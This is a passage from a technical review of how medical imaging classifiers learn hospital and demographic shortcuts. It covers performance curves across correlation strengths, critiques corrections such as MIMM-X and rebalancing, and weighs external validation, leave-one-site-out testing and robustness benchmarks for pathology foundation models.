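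A tester who probes for the site with one simple classifier may also wrongly conclude that a correction has removed it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes an experiment on bird photographs in which the background perfectly predicted the type of bird during training. After one existing correction to a middle layer, a newly fitted linear classifier could hardly detect the background there (AUROC 0.59). A nonlinear classifier still could (AUROC above 0.98), and linear classifiers could detect it again within two layers. In another run, penalizing one fixed direction in the embedding led the network to encode the background along a different direction, which the researchers countered by recalculating the direction at regular intervals during training.

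### Correcting several attributes at once

Real collections rarely have just one attribute that is correlated with the diagnosis. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends MIMM, which uses mutual information to separate a single attribute from the diagnosis, so that it can separate several at once. It also adjusts the weight of each task during training, so that easy attributes do not crowd out the diagnosis, and weights the attributes against each other.

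The researchers ran three experiments. In the first, a network judged from brain scans whether a person was under 51 or over 57, and the attributes were sex and the study that supplied the scan, UK Biobank or the German National Cohort. In the second, the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images, and the attributes were sex and age. In both, 90% of the training images in each class had the same value of each attribute, which gives a phi of about 0.8. The third experiment correlated only sex with fluid and left age and other lung diseases as they were in the dataset. The cells give accuracy on the aligned, balanced and inverted sets.

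| Training method | Age from brain scans | Fluid, sex and age correlated | Fluid, only sex correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 / 0.70 / 0.27 | 0.83 / 0.64 / 0.43 | 0.85 / 0.72 / 0.57 |
| Rebalancing | 0.92 / 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.71 / 0.69 |
| Distance correlation | 0.96 / 0.73 / 0.42 | 0.88 / 0.69 / 0.42 | 0.87 / 0.71 / 0.55 |
| MIMM, one attribute | 0.74 / 0.59 / 0.46 | 0.87 / 0.71 / 0.51 | not tested |
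| MIMM-X | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.77 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.73 / 0.70 |

Fay and colleagues judge a correction by how much accuracy drops from the aligned to the inverted set. For ordinary training on brain scans, their text gives a drop of 61.6 points, but the accuracies in their table imply 69.1. MIMM-X had the smallest drop on the brain scans, 1.4 points against 9.9 for rebalancing. But rebalancing scored 4.7 points higher on the balanced set and 7.6 points higher on the aligned one. If the correlation in the inverted set is as strong as in the training set but has the opposite sign, MIMM-X is ahead only below a phi of about -0.65. Its lead on the inverted set is 0.9 points on 538 images, which could easily be due to chance.

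On the chest X-rays, the drop is misleading in the opposite direction. MIMM-X lost more than rebalancing did between the aligned and inverted sets, but it was no worse on any set and was ahead by 0.1 and 0.8 points on the two inverted ones. Fay and colleagues object that rebalancing took more computing in the brain experiment because it more than tripled the number of training images. That is a fair objection, although rebalancing converged faster than the methods based on mutual information in the 2026 benchmark.

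Their study also contains a real example of a flat curve at chance. Without the two additions, MIMM-X had accuracies of 0.46, 0.54 and 0.54 on the aligned, balanced and inverted brain scans. Of the nine variants compared, only the complete MIMM-X had a smaller gap between the aligned and inverted sets. The version without the additions could still recognise sex and study from the parts of its embedding reserved for them, but it had stopped learning to judge age.

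The MIMM results illustrate how correcting a model's reliance on one attribute can leave its reliance on another. Fay and colleagues trained one MIMM network to ignore sex and another to ignore the study, and averaged the two. On brain scans with both correlations reversed, accuracy was 0.46, which is worse than guessing. If they had resampled only by the attribute that each network was trained to ignore, the curves might have looked flat. Müller and Berens warn similarly that COVID-19 models may have several redundant shortcuts and can switch to another when a developer removes one.

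A tester should therefore draw a separate curve for every recorded attribute, before and after the correction, keeping the mix of the other attributes fixed. A test set that reverses all the attributes together cannot show which one the model still uses. It can also make the curve nonlinear. Ordinary training on brain scans gave a score of 0.70 on the balanced set, well above 0.62, the midpoint between the scores on the aligned and inverted sets. This is probably because the balanced set includes people whose sex and study point to opposite age groups, so the two shortcuts cancel out.

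### Training data without counterexamples

Rebalancing needs at least a few rare cases to copy. The chest-drain experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* had none, because the drain predicted the diagnosis in all 1,152 training images.

The correction uses a network pretrained on chest X-rays, which stays frozen while a final linear layer learns the diagnosis from its embeddings. The researchers took 600 other images, 150 for each combination of drain and pneumothorax (present or absent). The difference between the average embedding with a drain and the average without one gives a direction for "drain". During training, a penalty limits how much the final layer's score changes along that direction.

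The paper reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever of the four groups the model handles worst. It was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% for the same kind of layer trained on balanced data. The corrected models came close to 56.0%, and the paper states that some exceeded it.

With equal margins, balanced accuracy at any phi is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so the curve can never fall below worst-group accuracy. But a model that guesses at random has a worst-group accuracy of 50%, so a rise from 33.3% to about 56% is compatible with a model that has learned little about pneumothorax. Only the curve's level could show whether that is the case.

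The test set is also small, with 25 patients in each group. An accuracy of 56% in one such group has a 95% interval of roughly ±20 points, and the three training runs behind each figure don't narrow it because they were all tested on the same patients. Reporting the lowest of four noisy group accuracies biases the figure downwards. A model with a true accuracy of 65% in every group would, on average, have a worst-group accuracy of about 55%. A correction could plausibly do better than balanced training, but this test can't establish that.

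In some versions, a language model chose the direction. It examined what individual features of the network highlighted and picked those that seemed to mark tubes or, more generally, anything that is not evidence of pneumothorax, such as electrode leads and image borders. The researchers say that building the direction this way requires no drain annotation. However, the direction came from the same 600 images, which were balanced by drain status, and the researchers chose the settings on a validation set with 25 patients from each group. A hospital without drain labels could not repeat the procedure as it stands.

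### Models that reason through named findings

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of named findings, such as an opacity in the lung, and a simple final layer then calculates the diagnosis from these alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the idea on photographs of birds whose backgrounds were tied to the species in training but changed in the test. These models relied on the background less than ordinary networks did. The paper's explanation is that several species share each concept, such as a wing colour, so the concept appears against many backgrounds. The paper also warns against expecting an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

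That explanation only partly applies to medicine. If nearly all patients with an opacity come from hospital A, the detector for "opacity" can learn A's signature as easily as a diagnostic network can. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (2024) summarises a 2023 study in which Yan and colleagues built four diagnostic benchmarks with age, sex or hospital system as the confounder. The outcome depended on the network that matched images to concepts. BioViL, which was trained on medical images and text, gave promising results, while MedCLIP, another medical network, did about as well as the general-purpose CLIP. Developers should therefore draw the curve for a concept model as they would for any other.

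### Choosing the settings without spoiling the test

Every correction has settings, such as the strength of its penalty, and the data used to choose them can determine whether it works. *Just Train Twice* (2021) found that worst-group accuracy on two collections of photographs fell sharply when the researchers tuned several corrections for average accuracy instead. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) explains that if the validation set has the same correlation as the training set, the shortcut still improves validation accuracy, so the developer picks a setting that preserves it.

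Tuning on the inverted test set has the opposite fault, because it makes the correction look better than it is. Suppose a developer compares 20 settings, each with a true balanced accuracy of 0.75, on the 250 images of the inverted set in the invented case. Each result has a standard error of 0.027. If the 20 results varied independently, the best would be about 0.80 on average. The real bias is smaller because the models share their test images, but it always favors the correction and grows with the number of settings.

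The sound alternative is a separate tuning set that contains cases from the rare groups. Many papers on new methods use one with plenty of these cases, either curated or drawn from a large collection. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* argues that this overstates how well corrections work in practice. It kept both the training and validation data small, with strong spurious correlations, and the validation sets then held so few rare cases that the choice of models and settings became unreliable.

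Puli and colleagues avoided both faults by choosing their models on held-out training data that they had reweighted to remove the correlation. Reweighting still needs some rare cases, which the final test also needs. In the test half of the invented collection, the rare groups have 100 images each. Setting aside half of every group for tuning raises the standard error of the slope from 0.017 to 0.024, and raises the smallest slope that the test would detect 80% of the time from about 0.05 to 0.07.

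## Comparison with hospitals the model has never seen

A performance curve describes a model's performance at the hospitals that supplied its training images. The slope of the curve alone doesn't predict how well the model will work on patients at another hospital that is considering buying it.

Suppose a new hospital, C, buys the mixed classifier from the invented case. If the network responds to C's images as it does to A's, sensitivity at C is 0.90 and specificity is 0.60. If it responds to them as it does to B's, sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity is 0.90. Balanced accuracy is 0.75 either way, which is the height of the line at a phi of 0. It would fall to the 0.66 of the inverted test set only if most of C's healthy patients had images resembling A's and most of its ill patients had images resembling B's. The level of the line is therefore the better forecast of balanced accuracy at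 C, while the slope indicates how far sensitivity and specificity may move in opposite directions.

The AUROC within one site is the closest forecast of the AUROC at C, because all of C's patients come from the same place, and adding the same amount to all their scores does not change their order. Both forecasts assume that the disease looks the same at C and that doctors there label it the same way.

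### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The 2018 study by Zech and colleagues allows a rough check. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. Because these rates differ so much, ranking images only by their hospital's rate gave an AUROC of 0.861 on a joint test set from Mount Sinai and NIH.

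The researchers trained networks on each of the two large sources and on both together. Indiana supplied no training data for the pneumonia networks.

| Training data | AUROC, internal test | AUROC, other large source | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

The pooled network's AUROC of 0.931 is mostly an effect of mixing the two hospitals' patients in the joint test set. Its AUROC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's test patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, about the same as for the networks trained at a single source. Nearly three quarters of the pairs in the joint test set compare an ill Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient. The weighted-sum formula for AUROC implies that the network ordered at least 97% of those pairs correctly.

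The opposite pairs, an ill NIH patient and a healthy Mount Sinai patient, make up less than 2% of the total, so the published figures contain little information about them. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the network ordered only about one in ten of these pairs correctly. AUROC on a balanced test set would then have been about 0.65, and the average slope above 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5.

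Although this network relied heavily on the hospital, it ranked Indiana's patients fairly well. Its AUROC there was 0.815 (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885), the highest of the three. The estimated balanced figure of 0.65 is far below that interval, while the within-site figures of 0.805 and 0.733 are much closer to the Indiana result.

The harm is more likely to appear once a hospital has to choose a threshold. Zech and colleagues compared predicted risk with actual risk for every pairing of training and test data. The slope of that relationship, which should be 1, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. They also reset the threshold on each test set to reach 95% sensitivity, which a new hospital could not do without labelled cases of its own. Even with the threshold reset, the pooled network's specificity was 0.706 on the joint test set and 0.230 at Indiana.

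### Five cohorts with set pneumonia rates

To test whether a skewed mix causes the loss, the same researchers built five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the rate was the same in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the cases were split between the two sources. The researchers trained a network on each cohort, then tested it on held-out patients from the same cohort and on all the Indiana images.

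| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, internal | AUROC, Indiana | 95% interval, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.552 to 0.730 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.548 to 0.752 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.645 to 0.819 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.616 to 0.790 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.591 to 0.775 |

In the two most skewed cohorts, 99% of the pneumonia cases came from one source, yet phi was only 0.22. With a disease this rare and two sources of equal size, phi cannot exceed 0.23.

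The internal scores rose without any sign of better diagnosis. A classifier could reach an overall AUROC of 0.87 in the most skewed cohorts and 0.83 in the milder ones by ranking every patient from the pneumonia-rich source above everyone else, while ranking patients within each source only as well as the balanced network did (AUROC 0.739). The networks' averages over the two directions of skew were also 0.87 and 0.83.

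Training phi and internal test phi changed together in this experiment, which inflates the gap between internal and external results. For the cohort most skewed towards Mount Sinai, the gap was 0.258. Compared with the balanced cohort, the internal score was 0.160 higher and the score at Indiana was 0.091 lower. The remaining 0.007 was already present in the balanced cohort. Testing the skewed networks on the balanced cohort's held-out patients would have separated the effect of training phi from that of test phi. The fixed division of patients would have allowed this test, but Zech and colleagues do not report it.

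The fall at Indiana matters most to a new hospital, but the evidence for it is weaker. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so each external AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.09. Zech and colleagues report significance tests between the skewed networks and the balanced one only for the internal scores, where all four skewed networks did better. For Indiana, they compared each network's score with its own internal score. All four skewed networks did worse at Indiana than the balanced network, and for both directions of skew, the stronger skew did worse. This pattern supports a real loss, but all five results depend on the same 39 pneumonia images.

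Within-site AUROC would forecast no loss if the skewed networks still ranked patients within a site as well as the balanced one did. A loss could arise if the skewed networks learned less about pneumonia, or if some Indiana images looked more like Mount Sinai's than others did, which would add noise to the ranking. The study does not report within-site results for the five cohorts, so its data can't separate these explanations.

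### What resampling cannot create

A resampled test set contains only the image signatures of its own hospitals. A new scanner may raise the scores of some patients more than others, or add noise that hides signs of the disease. Results from the single-source networks suggest that the resulting drop in performance can be substantial. These networks could not learn a link between hospital and pneumonia, because each was trained on one hospital system, but their AUROC still fell by 0.055 and 0.085 on the other large source. Shortcuts inside a hospital are a possible cause. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). However, department and pneumonia were only weakly correlated (phi of about 0.04).

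Hospital datasets also differ in how their images were labelled. Zech and colleagues used a language-processing program that marked a Mount Sinai image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, whereas human curators labelled the Indiana images from the reports. Resampling the Mount Sinai and NIH images would not reproduce the curators' decisions.

Resampling also cannot add kinds of patients that the collection lacks. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and the patients' average age was 63. All the Indiana patients were outpatients, with an average age of 50. Resampling by age would bring the averages closer, but most Mount Sinai images would still be of inpatients.

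Prevalence is a partial exception, because its effect can be calculated beyond the range in the data. When the pooled network flagged an image at Mount Sinai, it was right 49% of the time. At Indiana's prevalence of 1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 2%, and the actual figure was 1.3%. The calculation predicts most of the fall, but it assumes that Indiana's few cases are like a random sample of Mount Sinai's.

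These differences don't always lower performance. Zech and colleagues point out that a model tested internally on noisy labels could do better at an outside hospital where a doctor had picked out clear examples of ill and healthy patients.

### Leaving one site out

Leave-one-site-out testing trains a model on all sites but one, tests it on the missing site, and repeats this until every site has been left out once. Each test exposes the model to a real acquisition signature it has not seen, along with that site's patients and labeling rules. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses Camelyon17-WILDS, a public benchmark of the same kind, with training images from three hospitals and test images from a fourth.

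Unlike the performance curve, leave-one-site-out testing evaluates a training method, not one finished model. In a collection with two sites, A and B, leaving out A means training on B alone. Every training image then comes from the same site, so the site can't help the model predict the label. The procedure therefore removes the correlation that makes the pooled model unreliable.

In the pneumonia study, the two single-source networks scored 0.695 and 0.717 on the source they had not seen, well below the pooled network's 0.815 at Indiana. When one of three or more sites is held out, the training sites may still differ in how common the disease is, so each model can learn a shortcut that stops working at the held-out site. If that site has only ill patients or only healthy ones, AUROC can't be calculated there.

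The number of sites limits the precision, however many images each site supplies. Suppose five left-out sites give AUROCs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of their mean is 0.022. But if the results follow a bell curve, a 95% range for the next hospital extends about 0.15 to either side of the mean. The range is wide because hospitals differ and because five values give only a rough idea of how much.

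Developers have also used unseen hospitals to compare training methods. A 2021 benchmark, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization In Clinical Settings*, tested eight methods meant to help models work in new places and deliberately introduced confounding and sampling bias into clinical data. On unfamiliar data, none of the methods performed significantly better than ordinary training.

A developer with five sites could combine the two tests by training on four, drawing the curve on held-out patients from those four, and testing at the fifth. Each round would give both a slope and an external loss for the same model.

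### Estimating external performance from shuffled images

In 2024, Ong Ly and colleagues proposed a way to forecast external AUROC without outside data or site labels. It relies on the idea that signs of disease lie in how an image's pixels are arranged, while many acquisition differences also show in its overall distribution of brightness.

1. Train a model in the ordinary way and measure its internal AUROC.
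2. Shuffle the pixels within every image at random, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the brightness values.
3. Train a second model of the same design on the shuffled images and measure its AUROC on shuffled test images.
4. Subtract the shuffled model's AUROC from the ordinary one and add 0.5, the AUROC of guessing.

They shuffled the signal over time in heart tracings and lung sounds, and shuffled the words and letters in clinical notes. The table gives eight of their eleven comparisons.

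| Training data | External data | Internal | Shuffled | Forecast | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, public | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung CT, diagnostic | Lung CT, radiotherapy planning | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
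| Heart tracings, German | Heart tracings, Russian | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds, public | Lung sounds, Jordan | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Clinical notes, Boston | Clinical notes, Toronto | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The other three comparisons used the NIH X-rays as external data, and their forecasts were 0.03 to 0.05 too low. Across all eleven comparisons, the forecasts were off by 0.046 on average, while the ordinary internal scores were off by 0.17. But the external results lie close together, so guessing 0.70 every time would have been off by only 0.056 on average. That guess relies on hindsight. Even so, eleven comparisons are too few to show that the method can tell which models will hold up at a new hospital.

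The method's forecast was furthest off for the heart tracings. The shuffled model scored 0.88, almost as well as the ordinary one, so the method forecast performance near chance, but the actual AUROC was 0.70. Either some of the information that survived shuffling was real medical signal, or the ordinary model was relying on the shape of the heartbeat after all. Ong Ly and colleagues give a similar example for X-rays, where obesity may be visible in the brightness values and is also a risk factor for an enlarged heart. The method can also forecast too high a score, because a shortcut with a shape, such as a text marker, may leave the brightness distribution almost unchanged.

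The method's subtraction assumes that the first model uses everything a second model can learn from shuffled images. It therefore measures whether acquisition differences are detectable and useful, not whether the first model uses them. A performance curve measures use directly, but only for recorded attributes.

### When an outside test exposes a shortcut

If a shortcut also works at the new hospital, as chest drains did, external validation does not detect it. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warned of this in 2020.

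When researchers train many machine-learning models and test each on familiar and shifted data, the models that do better on the familiar data usually do better on the shifted data too. If this pattern, called accuracy on the line, always held, a developer could choose the model with the best internal score and ignore shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern is an artefact of the test sets. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a spurious feature, and show that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on it. Many of the image sets they checked,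 from two widely used collections, are misspecified by this definition.

In the invented case, the mixed classifier's balanced accuracy is 0.75 + 0.15 × phi and the disease-only classifier's is 0.80 at every phi, so the two lines cross at a phi of 0.33. If images resembling A's still came mostly from ill patients in an outside test set, with a phi above 0.33, the set would favour the mixed classifier and could not expose the shortcut, however many new hospitals contributed to it. A resampled inverted set avoids this problem for the recorded attribute because the tester deliberately sets phi below the crossing point.

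Averages over an outside test set can also hide a shortcut. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches shifted data for subsets where the usual ranking of models reverses. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second, although their average there was high. A search for reversals will find some by chance in any test set, so the finding is more convincing if models not used in the search also do poorly on the same patients.

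Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that incorrect labels can reverse the positive relationship between internal accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. They trained more than 400 networks to recognise objects in satellite images, in a collection where the type of object was correlated with the region of the world. When they also corrupted labels at random, with a probability of 0.5, and trained the networks until they fitted every training label, networks with higher internal accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted test set. Without label errors, the relationship was positive despite the correlation between object and region. It was also positive, though weaker, for networks that had not fitted every wrong label.

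Their theorem for linear classifiers explains the mechanism. Suppose the classifier gives some weight to k features that have nothing to do with the label, and a new environment moves those features in a direction that lowers the score. A case that the classifier correctly called positive then becomes an error with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k × (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on the irrelevant features, γ measures how strongly the shift pushes against them, σ is the shift's random spread, and C is the highest score before the shift. The result requires C to be at most τγk. For large k, Γ grows roughly in proportion to k. Memorising wrong labels makes the classifier use more irrelevant features, and in simulations more training data raised internal accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift.

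Labels taken from radiology reports also contain errors, though presumably far fewer than in the satellite experiment. When a developer uses a performance curve to compare corrections, the one with the best aligned score may not be the best at a new hospital, especially if the networks have fitted their training labels perfectly.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

In pathology, concern has shifted to foundation models, large networks trained on unlabelled tissue images that developers then adapt to many diagnostic tasks. A hospital signature in such a network can pass into every product built on it. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 medical centres, and applied it to 20 foundation models.

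One of its measures, the robustness index, is based on which images lie close together in a network's features. It is high if neighbours tend to share a tissue class and low if they tend to share a hospital. All 20 models fell short, and those with a lower index tended to generalise worse in diagnostic tasks. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises earlier figures, in which the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and models trained on more data tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.69).

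analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* (2026) reports that the models' features identified the hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy. It also describes a clearly malignant sample that a model called healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy tissue. This is the rare group of the two-site case, and a balanced or inverted test set would be full of such samples. Kömen and colleagues found that corrections applied after training reduced the risk of these errors but did not eliminate it.

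The index describes what the features encode, so it has the same limitation as other detectability measures. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also objects that the index leaves out images without neighbours of the relevant kinds, so two networks may be scored on different subsets of the data. Developers can also raise the index directly. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains of 0.048 to 0.366 for every network it retrained, with a comparatively small loss in how well neighbouring images matched by class. A separate test at an unfamiliar hospital is needed to find out whether such a gain carries over.

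*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) is closer to the resampled test. It examined whole-slide diagnoses across the full range of Cramér's V between centre and label. Balanced accuracy fell as the correlation rose for most combinations of network and data set. CONCH and KEEP, two networks trained on both images and text, had the features least organised by centre and also performed well on breast cancer slides when the correlation was strong. The method of combining a slide's patches into one diagnosis also affected the results, so a developer can't infer a finished product's slope from its foundation model's index.
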